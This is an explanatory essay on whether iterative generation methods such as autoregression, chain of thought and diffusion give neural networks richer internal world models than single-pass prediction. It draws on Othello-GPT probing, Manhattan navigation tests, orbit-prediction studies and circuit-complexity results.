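# Whether iterative generation yields richer internal world models than single-pass prediction

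## Iterative generation and single-pass prediction

A neural network turns an input into an output by sending numbers through a stack of layers. One run through the stack is a forward pass. Engineers fix the number of layers when they build the network, so a pass does about as much computation on an easy input as on a hard one of the same size. In single-pass prediction, the network produces its whole answer in one forward pass, as when a classifier labels a photograph or a network maps today's weather readings to tomorrow's temperature. In iterative generation, the network runs many times, and each pass works from the results of the earlier ones. Chatbots write replies this way, and image generators turn noise into pictures. The partial output is the unfinished text, image or plan that the next pass takes as input.

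An internal world model is a representation inside a network that tracks the state of an environment and how it changes, and that the network uses. A network that predicts chess moves would have one if its activations recorded where the pieces stand and its predictions depended on that record. Several researchers have suggested that systems that build their output in steps, rather than in a single pass, form better world models or make better use of them. However, "iterative" covers different mechanisms, and the suggestion means something different for each.

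### Ways of repeating a forward pass

Most language models are autoregressive. They write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using the factorisation

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\,P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\cdots P(w_N\mid w_1,\dots,w_{N-1}),$$

where $w_n$ is the token at position $n$, $N$ is the length of the text, and each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise $-\sum_n \log P_\theta(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$, the penalty for giving low probability to the token that really came next. During training the network reads real text rather than its own output (teacher forcing), and this, as Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, points out, lets a transformer learn from every position in parallel.

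Each step passes a token to the next. Implementations also cache activations from earlier positions, but the tokens fully determine those activations, so the cache only saves recomputation. Earlier tokens stay fixed. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the method's limits, since the model has to commit to its choices in order and cannot easily revisit them.

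In chain of thought, an autoregressive model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, so it can use earlier steps, such as a subtotal or a list of cases, when it generates the answer. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models*, describe the effect as extra computational depth that grows with the number of tokens. Training with the next-token loss already teaches a model to write such text, and developers commonly add reinforcement learning that rewards chains ending in a correct answer. A mistake in the chain remains in the model's context, though later text can correct it.

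Masked diffusion drops the left-to-right order. The training procedure hides some of the tokens in a text and the network learns to fill them in. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, train their model iLLaDA to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{n\in H}\log P_\theta(w_n\mid \tilde w)\Big].$$

Here $w_n$ is again the true token at position $n$. Each token is hidden with probability $r$, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1 during training. $H$ is the set of hidden positions, and $\tilde w$ is the text with a mask token at each of them. The sum runs over $H$, so only hidden tokens contribute to it. The factor $1/r$ stops heavily masked texts from dominating, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over texts, masking rates and masks. To generate text, the model starts from a block of masks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the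 predictions with the highest confidence and leaves the rest masked for the next pass. Only the kept tokens carry over from one step to the next. In this basic form they are final, although some variants mask them again or edit them.

When the network fills several gaps in one pass, it cannot take account of the other choices made in that pass. If a sentence could end in "San Francisco" or "Los Angeles", two separate draws may give "San Angeles". *Train the Sampler You Run* (2026) measured how much worse LLaDA, iLLaDA's predecessor, performed when it filled more tokens per step, using blocks of 32 tokens. In its tests, fine-tuning aimed at this problem closed 66 to 91% of the original gap between two and four tokens per step, but four still performed worse.

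Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses random tokens as noise instead of masks. It starts from a block of 256 random vocabulary tokens and replaces them over about 12 passes. The training loss is again a cross-entropy against the clean text, but over every position in the block. Any token in the block can change until the block is finished, and the block then stays fixed while the model generates the next one. DiffusionGemma also carries a vector for each position from one pass to the next, computed from its previous probabilities, so it can keep track of two likely words before settling on one. The report gives the example of an arithmetic problem with the instruction to state the answer first. The autoregressive Gemma 4 wrote −1, then calculated −25 and had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma's first pass also favoured −1, but the second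 moved to −15 and the block settled on −25 after five passes. This example shows that the model can revise an answer, but the developers chose it, so it is little evidence of how often that happens.

Continuous diffusion works on numbers rather than tokens, and it dominates image and video generation. Flow matching is a common way to train such a model. Take a real image $x$ and an array $\varepsilon$ of random noise of the same size, and blend them: $x_s=(1-s)\varepsilon+s\,x$, with $s$ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the image). The network $v_\theta$ learns the direction from noise to image:

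$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,x,\varepsilon}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_s,s)-(x-\varepsilon)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

The double bars measure the distance between the predicted and the true direction. Generation starts from noise and, in a 20-step run, moves a twentieth of the way along the predicted direction at each pass. The whole canvas carries over from one step to the next, and every number in it can still change at the last step. In *Perspectives on diffusion*, Dieleman compares the procedure to a recurrent network whose hidden state is the canvas, except that training covers only one step at a time. The user chooses the number of steps after training. Applying the method to text requires first turning each token into a vector. This approach to text largely gave way to discrete diffusion after 2023 but was revived in 2026.

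A looped model applies the same layers several times to its hidden state, the array of activations, before it outputs anything. Each loop passes the whole hidden state to the next, and later loops can overwrite any part of it. The usual prediction loss, applied after the last loop, trains all the loops together.

### Systems that answer in one pass

In the simplest case, regression, a network $f$ is trained to minimise the squared error $\mathbb{E}\lVert f(c)-y\rVert^2$ between its output and the true outcome $y$, given a context $c$. It learns to output the average of the possible outcomes. If cars at a fork go left half the time and right the other half, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the two paths, which runs straight into the divider.

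A flow model stopped after one step does the same thing. At $s=0$ its input is pure noise and holds no information about the image, so the best direction it can predict is $\mathbb{E}[x]-\varepsilon$, and a single full step lands on $\varepsilon+(\mathbb{E}[x]-\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}[x]$, the average image. With more steps, the intermediate image shifts slightly to the left or the right, and the next pass takes that shift as input and continues it. Repetition here lets the model settle on one outcome, which is useful but different from knowing more about roads.

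One-step generators produce a definite outcome in a single pass by taking random noise as a second input, which selects among the possibilities. Developers train some of them against a second network that tries to tell real samples from generated ones, and train others by distillation, to reproduce the outputs of a many-step model. Predictors of latent features avoid the problem differently. An encoder $e$ turns both the context $c$ and the outcome $y$ into feature vectors, and a predictor $g$ learns to make $g(e(c))$ close to $e(y)$. The features can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. Training needs a safeguard to stop the encoder from mapping every input to the same vector, which would bring the error to zero.

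### What counts as one pass

The table counts passes for a 16-token output. The last column gives the number of layers that run one after another, assuming a 32-layer network, the same depth as iLLaDA. The loop count and reasoning length are arbitrary.

| System | Forward passes | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass prediction | 1 | 32 |
| Masked diffusion, four tokens a step | 4 | 128 |
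| Autoregression | 16 | 512 |
| Continuous flow, 20 steps | 20 | 640 |
| Autoregression, all layers looped four times | 16 | 2,048 |
| Autoregression after 100 tokens of reasoning | 116 | 3,712 |

The layer counts overstate what a long chain can do, because each step passes only its output back to the bottom layer. One token from a vocabulary of iLLaDA's size (155,136 entries) holds at most about 17 bits, while a looped model of the same width would pass back 4,096 numbers per position.

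In the table, the masked diffusion model uses a quarter as many forward passes as plain autoregression, even though diffusion language models are the ones usually described as iterative. The difference is larger in the real systems. Google DeepMind reports that across its tests, DiffusionGemma needs less than 5% of the forward passes that the autoregressive Gemma 4 does, partly because DiffusionGemma's answers are shorter.

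Researchers also disagree about whether an ordinary language model is iterative or single-pass. Gladstone and colleagues treat it as single-pass because it predicts each token in one pass, while Dieleman treats autoregression as one of several iterative processes because it builds the sequence in many steps. Both are right, but the first classification applies to the token and the second to the whole sequence. Similarly, a video model that predicts each frame in one pass is single-pass for each frame but iterative over a hundred frames. A finding that "iterative models do better" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the unit is the token, the frame or the whole sequence.

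Iterative generation may differ from single-pass prediction in its training signal, its serial computation or its storage. A masked diffusion model learns to fill gaps from the text on both sides at every masking rate, whereas an autoregressive model learns to predict each token only from the text before it. Any effect of this training on the network's representations is in the weights before generation begins, so it should be detectable in a single pass. Serial computation consists of operations that must wait for each other's results. Storage is available when the partial output holds information such as a running total or the position of a piece, which later passes can read instead of working it out again. A trained denoiser run for one pass has only the training signal. Extra loops add serial computation without a written record, while chain of thought adds both the computation and the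 record.

After DiffusionGemma's first stage of fine-tuning, its scores kept rising as Google DeepMind raised the limit on generation steps to 192. After a second stage, which combined reinforcement learning with distillation into fewer steps, the gains tailed off beyond 48. The second stage seems to have provided some of the improvement that had previously required extra steps, although the reinforcement learning makes it hard to say how much.

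### Who claimed that iteration matters

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an early and influential version in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His slides from that April describe the procedure, which LeCun (2022) calls Mode-2. A world model predicts the next state $s[t+1]=\mathrm{Pred}(s[t],a[t])$ from the current state and an action $a[t]$, a cost module $C$ scores each predicted state, and the system searches for the actions that minimise the total cost, using gradient descent or a tree search. It then carries out the first action or first few. LeCun calls the general idea inference by optimisation. In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he applied it to chemistry, where a good predictive model could be used to search for interventions that give a compound a desired property.

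This scheme uses iteration to search for actions with a world model. The predictor can be a single-pass network working on latent features, and LeCun does not argue that the search improves it. He also describes how to remove the iteration later, by using the optimised actions as targets to train a policy that acts in one pass (Mode-1).

*Video generation models as world simulators* (OpenAI, 2024) presented Sora, a diffusion model for video. In some of its videos, scenes kept their three-dimensional layout as the camera moved, and objects persisted while out of view. OpenAI took these results as signs that scaling up video models could lead to general simulators of the physical world, though it acknowledged failures such as glass that did not shatter properly. It attributed the results to scale and did not test whether the denoising steps mattered. Videos that look right are also indirect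 evidence of what a network represents.

Gladstone and colleagues make the most direct case for iteration. They argue that people spend longer on harder predictions and can judge whether a prediction is plausible, while a network that makes each prediction in one pass can do neither. Their model assigns an energy $E_\theta(c,\hat y)$ to a context $c$ and a guess $\hat y$ about the next state, with low energy for a good match. It starts from a random guess, repeatedly adjusts $\hat y$ to lower the energy, and is trained to end near the true next state. They classify diffusion models as able to vary the amount of computation but unable to evaluate the result. In computer vision, they report better scaling with data and computing time than standard transformers, but for text they report only promising early results. These scaling curves measure prediction error, so inferring a richer world model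 from them depends on the analogy with human thought.

An opposing view is that predicting well in one pass already requires a model of the world. Consider a network that predicts the next move in records of chess games. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces stand, and most games soon reach positions that no earlier record contains. The network can't rely on memorised continuations there, so to keep its error low it must track the position internally. This argument applies regardless of the number of passes. Gladstone and colleagues accept a weak form of it, since they class every autoregressive model as a world model because it maps past observations to the next one, a definition that concerns only inputs and outputs. The stronger claim, that the network has a model of the world inside it, depends on how accurate the predictions must be. A patchwork of rules of thumb can reach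 a respectable average error and still fail on odd positions, and for some environments one pass may be too short to compute the next state.

### Diffusion language models in late 2026

Ordinary benchmarks in the developers' own papers mostly do not show the advantage one might expect if generating by refinement were much better in general. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4, and the resulting model can still generate text from left to right, which allows an unusual comparison of the two methods on the same weights. All scores are with reasoning switched on.

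| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | Same weights, autoregressive | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

Gemma 4's speed includes the benefit of a drafting technique that was not used for the middle column. With the same weights, generating one token per pass scored 15 points higher than generating about 20 on the hardest mathematics, but almost no higher on the easiest. Google DeepMind attributes the gap with Gemma 4 to the short retraining, a second stage that aimed at speed, and an architecture and data mixture taken from an autoregressive model. These are fair reasons not to draw conclusions about diffusion in general from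 the table.

iLLaDA is the better test of that, because Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch, on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning it averages 63.9 over eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from 2024 that had 18 trillion. Even that small lead is fragile. A scoring rule that Nie and colleagues chose because it worked better on multiple-choice questions added 0.6 points on one of the eight and 2.3 on another, which accounts for more than half of the difference in the averages. After instruction tuning iLLaDA falls behind, 67.1 to 77.1. Nie and colleagues think the main reason is that Qwen2.5 had reinforcement learning and iLLaDA did not, and they say plainly that they have no fully matched comparison. The boldest commercial claim comes from Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, which puts the company's largest diffusion model level with "cost-optimized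 frontier models" such as Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper tier of what the big laboratories sell.

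## What a richer internal world model would be

Benchmark scores measure answers, and a system can give good answers without a model of the environment. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game moves legally in more than 99% of positions. Comparing the world models of two networks therefore requires a definition of a world model that refers to the network's internals, and tests that a network can fail even when its answers look fine.

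### A definition and what it excludes

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer such a definition, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the example. A camera turns the living room into an image, and a network turns the image into motor commands. Let $w$ be the state of the room, $\alpha(w)$ the camera image, and $f_1$ the part of the network up to some chosen layer, so that $f_1(\alpha(w))$ stands for the activations at that layer. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions $g$ and $\varphi$ with

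$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w).$$

Here $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and $g$ computes the same description from the activations. "Simple" usually means linear for $g$. Without that limit, $g$ could be a vision system that works out the position itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

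Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. Otherwise a network given the robot's coordinates as input would qualify without computing anything. It is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output, since a network trained to report the robot's position is bound to represent it. It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it, so even a perfectly accurate record of the robot's position fails if the later layers don't use it. The definition covers only states, but an internal world model in the full sense must also represent how the room changes when the robot moves.

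This definition excludes several things that are called world models or mistaken for them. A lookup table covering every sequence of moves in noughts and crosses predicts the board perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no use in calling it a model of the game. Memorised statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which, work on familiar sequences but can fail on new ones. Engineers also use "world model" for a simulator, a network trained to predict the next video frame or the next state of a game. The term then describes the network's task, and the network need not contain a world model in the sense defined here, however convincing its videos look.

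### Tests on Othello-GPT

Much of the experimental work has used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. The network receives only the list of squares played, never the board or the rules. Because discs keep changing colour, working out the board from this list takes some computation.

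The simplest test is behavioural. Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening of the four possible, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memory of whole games cannot explain the result.

A probe, here a small two-layer classifier trained on the activations of the seventh layer, misclassified the contents of an Othello square 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, which is the right baseline because even random weights pass on some information about the moves. Linear probes had error rates above 20% when the labels were black and white. They worked when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised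 Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier errors therefore came from the choice of labels and don't count against definitions built on linear readouts. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report 99.4% accuracy for a linear probe with the player and opponent labels.

Neither kind of probe shows that the network uses the board representation, so Li and colleagues tested this by intervening. They picked a square, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified it as a different colour, and let the network finish its pass. If the board representation drives the output, the predicted moves should now be the legal ones for the altered board. On average the predictions contained 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones left out), against 2.68 with no intervention. On boards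 that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This last result is the hardest to explain by memorised statistics, since no training game contains such a position. It also supports the view that single-pass prediction can produce a world model, because the network computes the board and the legal moves within one forward pass.

Even an accurate probe can mislead. A model has thousands of activations, and some linear combination of them may match a property of the world by accident. The property may also already be present in the input. Counts of which words occur together contain a rough map of the world's geography, so finding such a map inside a language model is weak evidence that the model worked it out. In Othello, the list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, so only the colours of the discs test whether the model has worked out the state of the board.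 Failed probes are also hard to interpret, since the black-and-white labels had made an existing linear representation look absent.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) adds that 64 separate classifiers, one per square, do not show how the squares relate to each other. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and compared the models with one another instead of with a labelled board. A mapping learned without paired examples aligned the models' representations with up to 99% accuracy, which Yuan and Søgaard consider much stronger evidence than the earlier probes. The agreement shows that the result is not specific to one architecture. However, models trained on the same games could also agree because they encode the list of moves in similar ways, so agreement alone doesn't show that they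 share a representation of the board.

Their behavioural results are weaker. After training on all the random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, errors rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, and they were between 22% and 37% for models trained on championship games instead. Yuan and Søgaard attribute this to the difficulty of looking further ahead. That is a strange explanation for random games, because the position after one legal move is as ordinary as any other, so the next move should be about as easy.

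### From boards to rules

The same state can change in different ways under different rules, and a network could represent either the state or the rules without the other. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of two games to study this. In the NoMidFlip variant, a move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line, so the same list of moves can produce different boards in the two games. The network used a shared representation for both games. Adding a direction from one game's probe to the activations changed the represented board in the other game almost as well as adding the matching direction from that game's own probe. For another mixture, Chawla and colleagues scrambled the names of the squares in one game. The two sets of probe directions then looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised the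 similarity to 0.98. Random directions reach only 0.68 after the same treatment.

The model represents the rules partly separately from the board. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers indicates which of the two games is in progress. Chawla and colleagues intervened on this circuit in games that were still legal under both sets of rules. The share of probability on next moves legal only in Othello rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they pushed the circuit in one direction and fell to 0.01 when they pushed it in the other. A related intervention on the fifth layer changed which rules the moves followed but barely changed the model's representation of the board.

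Cao and colleagues test more directly whether Othello-GPT represents the rules. They replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and trained a linear probe on the activations at that move. The probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, though Othello-GPT's training data contained no illegal moves. When the probe also had to identify the broken rule (playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, or making a move that only the opponent could make), accuracy was 78%. A detector that used no labels, only the distance between activations at consecutive moves, did worse, ranking a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. Some of this signal may reflect only the unfamiliarity of illegal moves, although unfamiliarity alone would not separate the three rules so well.

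Another of their experiments comes closer to testing transitions. For each of 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc, they found an alternative legal move from the same position that leaves this disc alone. A probe's reading of the disc's colour differed sharply between the two continuations, as the rules require. Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether the legality signal affects what the network does next. They also had the network generate 1,000 complete games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 were legal throughout. This implies that roughly 0.2% of moves were illegal, far more than the 0.01% for top predictions, partly because sampling sometimes picks a move to which the network assigns a low probability.

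### Two routes to the same place

Vafa and colleagues test for a world model without examining the network's internals. Their method applies to any environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences lead to the same state, the same continuations must be possible after both, and a network that allows different ones makes a *compression* error. If two sequences lead to different states, some continuation must be possible after one and not the other, and a network that misses this difference makes a *distinction* error. The continuation that distinguishes two states may have to be long. In a tall version of Connect Four, two boards can have the same legal moves for hundreds of turns, so checking only the next move reveals little.

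"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" trained transformers on directions for trips through Manhattan's street network, which has 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gives a start, a destination and then turns such as "north" or "east". One set of trips followed the shortest paths, another followed the shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third followed random routes.

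| Training trips | Next turn legal | Location correct (probe) | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The compression score is 1 if the network always treats two routes alike when they lead to the same intersection and have the same destination ahead. Distinction recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network gets right. All three networks look excellent by the usual measures, and the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route in 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, only 69% of its trips stayed valid. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's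 directions contained streets in impossible orientations and flyovers across Manhattan.

The scoring may overstate the errors of the network trained on shortest paths. The test treats a turn as possible if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and training on shortest paths would tend to push legal but wasteful turns below that. Some of the network's "errors" may show only that it learned which turns drivers take instead of which turns exist. But this problem hardly applies to the network trained on random walks, which still failed to match up half of the states. The detour results don't depend on a threshold either.

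For Othello, the results depended on the training data. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, even though probes could read the board from both (with about 2% and 9% errors, respectively). Language models that reason in text also did poorly on the test. GPT-4 solved all of a set of small seating puzzles but scored 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a new statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. Vafa and colleagues had prompted it to write out its reasoning before each answer, so generating in many steps did not by itself produce consistency. However, these are 2024 models, and the experiment had no control without the reasoning.

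### Carrying a law to a new task

Astronomers could predict the planets from Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained them, and only Newton's laws said anything about other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use this as a model for a further test. They fine-tune a network on a small new task that depends only on the state of the environment, then look at how it fills in the cases it was not shown. In the simplest version, the task gives every state a random label, 0 or 1. Write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the network's answer to sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on a small dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the state that $x$ leads to. The two scores are

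$$R=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$
$$S=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

$R$ is high if the network always gives the same output for the same state, and $S$ is high if it often gives different outputs for different states. Both are necessary because a network that always outputs 0 gets a perfect $R$ but an $S$ of zero.

For the physics version, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted planets' positions, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet at each point. The forces it predicted were poor, and a search for a formula that fit them produced a meaningless law that differed for each slice of the data. Networks trained on Othello tended to carry labels over between boards that allowed the same next moves, even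 when the boards differed. So even when a probe can read the full board from a network, the network may use coarser information on a new task, such as which moves are legal.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit failure to the input format. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. After training, its token vectors preserved the large-scale layout but scrambled the fine detail, so a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on the squared distance to the sun, which no later layer can compute well from these vectors. Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network then fitted an ellipse and continued it when it had a long stretch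 of past positions, but came to represent forces when it had only the most recent ones.

Limiting the window builds part of the physics into the network, since Newton's laws need only the current position and velocity. But all these networks generate one position after another, and what they represent still depends heavily on the format of the data and how much of the past they receive. If we compare iterative and single-pass networks without controlling for factors like these, we could easily mistake their effects for an effect of iteration.

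### Separate meanings of "richer"

"Richer" could refer to which variables a network represents, how accurately it represents them, whether it represents transitions as well as states, whether its output depends on these representations, or whether they transfer to new tasks. In practice, a network can be richer in one of these senses but not another. The long-window orbit network represents the shape of the whole orbit, and the short-window one represents the force at each moment. Neither set of variables includes the other, so it makes little sense to call one network richer without naming a purpose.

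Whether a single-game or mixed-game Othello network has the richer world model also depends on the measure. Chawla and colleagues found that probes read the board somewhat less accurately in networks trained on two games, but those networks have two sets of rules available instead of one. In Manhattan, the network trained with simulated traffic scores slightly higher on the location probe and on distinction, while the plain shortest-path network scores higher on compression and on handling detours. The traffic network is 17 times as large and was trained on about ten times as many trips.

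Whether a network's output depends on its representation is the easiest of these criteria to overlook, because a probe cannot detect when it doesn't. One network might represent a chessboard perfectly but ignore that representation in its later layers, while another chooses every move using a rough representation. A probe would score the first network higher, even though its representation has no effect on its moves. Transfer is a separate criterion, because a network can predict orbits almost perfectly, using exactly the variables it represents, and those variables may still be no use for predicting forces. An experiment that finds higher probe accuracy in a diffusion model than in an autoregressive one would show which representation is more accurate, but not how the models compare on the other criteria.

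### Order that no step represents

Iteration adds a complication, since a system that reads its own partial output can hold information outside the network. A standard simulation from physics shows how far this can go. Take a large square grid of magnetic spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). A Gibbs sampler visits the spins one at a time and redraws each from its four neighbours, with

$$P(\text{up})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2\beta h)},$$

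where $h$ is the sum of the neighbours' spins and $\beta$ sets how strongly spins tend to align. At $\beta=0.5$, a spin with four up neighbours turns up with probability 0.98. With three up and one down the probability is 0.88, and with two of each it is 0.5. Starting from random spins, small patches of agreement form and merge into larger ones, and in the long run about 96% of the spins point the same way. If $\beta$ is below about 0.44, no such order appears however long the sampler runs.

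Suppose a tiny neural network computes the update. Its input is four numbers, and it only has to represent $h$. It has no activation for a patch, a boundary or the overall direction of the grid. A probe for the overall direction would still do well, because once the grid is ordered, a single neighbour's spin matches the majority direction about 96% of the time. But the same readout works on the raw input, so the probe's success does not meet the condition that a world model be learned. An intervention also shows that the network does not track the overall direction, since reversing every spin in the grid except the four neighbours leaves the probability for the next spin unchanged.

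The order is in the grid, which is the sampler's partial output. If the grid counts as part of the model, then the system represents the majority direction, since the average of the spins gives it. But the grid is also the system's input and output, so this representation is neither learned nor emergent. If that were enough for a world model, any program that draws a picture would have a world model of whatever it draws.

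Leaving out the partial output altogether would exclude text that a model uses as an internal representation. For example, a language model might write down where every chess piece stands after each move and read the list before choosing the next one. It seems arbitrary to dismiss this list because it consists of text. The list differs from the spin grid in how a single step uses it. If the rook is moved in the list and the model relies on the list, its next move changes to suit the new position. A single update of the sampler responds only to four spins, not to the majority direction.

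It seems best to use "internal world model" only for what the activations represent during a pass, and to treat the partial output as storage. Researchers can test that storage separately by editing its contents and checking whether the next step changes as the new state would require. By this definition, the hidden state of a looped model is internal. The vectors that DiffusionGemma carries between passes are a borderline case, because they derive from its output probabilities but never appear in the text.

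## What repeated steps add to a computation

The theoretical case for iteration is that it lets a network compute more before it answers. Some facts about an environment depend on a long series of events and can be found only by working through the events in order, using each result to get the next. A forward pass can carry out only a fixed number of these steps because it has a fixed number of layers, but a system that runs the network repeatedly can carry out as many as time allows. If this is right, an iterative system can represent states of the environment that no single pass could work out.

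Suppose someone hides a coin under one of five cups and rearranges the cups 1,000 times, and a network must work out the coin's position from the list of rearrangements. A system that updates the position after every rearrangement will find the coin. A network with 32 layers has too few layers to make those updates one after another in a single pass, so it needs another method, and whether one exists depends on the environment. Even where none exists, trained systems that can take extra steps may or may not use them to track the position.

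### Choosing the parts of an output together

Repeated steps also prevent mismatched outputs such as "San Angeles", a simpler benefit that is easy to confuse with extra computation. Suppose a model must produce two letters, and the only valid outputs are AA and BB, equally likely. A masked diffusion model that fills both places in one pass draws each letter separately, with even odds of A or B, so it produces AA, AB, BA and BB equally often and is right half the time. If it fills the first place and then runs again, it can copy the first letter and is always right. With ten letters that must all match, one pass succeeds once in 512 attempts on average, while two passes always succeed because the other nine letters depend only on the first.

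Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trace the problem to the form of a denoising step. For two places in a masked text $\tilde w$, the step uses

$$q(w_1,w_2\mid\tilde w)=q(w_1\mid\tilde w)\,q(w_2\mid\tilde w),$$

and no choice of the two factors on the right gives AA and BB a probability of one half each.

A one-pass network can also avoid this failure if it receives a random number $z$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input that both output positions read. It can then produce AA when $z$ is below one half and BB otherwise, which is always valid and takes a single comparison. One-step image generators use their noise input in the same way. The original failure came from drawing the letters separately after the network had finished, so it isn't evidence of a gap in what the network had learned. The masked model's weights already contained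 the rule that the letters match, since the model applied it on its second pass.

Separate draws also cannot conflict if the input determines the answer. A sudoku has one solution, so an ideal predictor would give the right digit in every cell a probability of 1. A real network may be unable to do enough computation in one pass to work out those digits.

### How much a single pass can compute

Theorists compare networks to circuits, which are layers of simple gates. Some gates compute AND, OR or NOT, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if such circuits can solve it for every input length $n$ with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. A transformer's forward pass is similar because a longer text adds parallel work but no layers.

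*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier work showing that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in TC0. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if such a transformer also rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, it can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class without majority gates.

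TC0 still covers a lot, including addition, multiplication and counting, and many processes that look sequential can be computed within it by a shortcut. If a robot moves around an open floor, its position after 1,000 moves depends only on how many times it moved in each direction. A network can count these moves all at once, without working out the 999 positions in between. So the argument holds only when events happen one after another and the environment has no such shortcut.

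There is probably no shortcut for tracking five shuffled cups. Nobody has found constant-depth circuits that can do it, and their existence would mean that the complexity class TC0 equals NC1, a class that contains it. Most theorists believe the two are different. A shortcut does exist for four cups, because the possible rearrangements of four objects have a simpler algebraic structure. An environment's apparent complexity is therefore a poor guide to whether a single pass can handle it.

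Even for five cups, the depth a network needs grows slowly with the length of the list. Two successive rearrangements amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine the 1,000 rearrangements in pairs to get 500, combine those to get 250, and finish in ten rounds. If a round takes three layers, 32 layers are enough, and a list twice as long needs only one more round. The theorem shows that, if the conjecture about NC1 holds, a network of fixed depth must fail once the list is long enough. It does not rule out success by a network that is large enough for the longest list it will be given. Othello-GPT's eight layers were enough for games of at most 60 moves.

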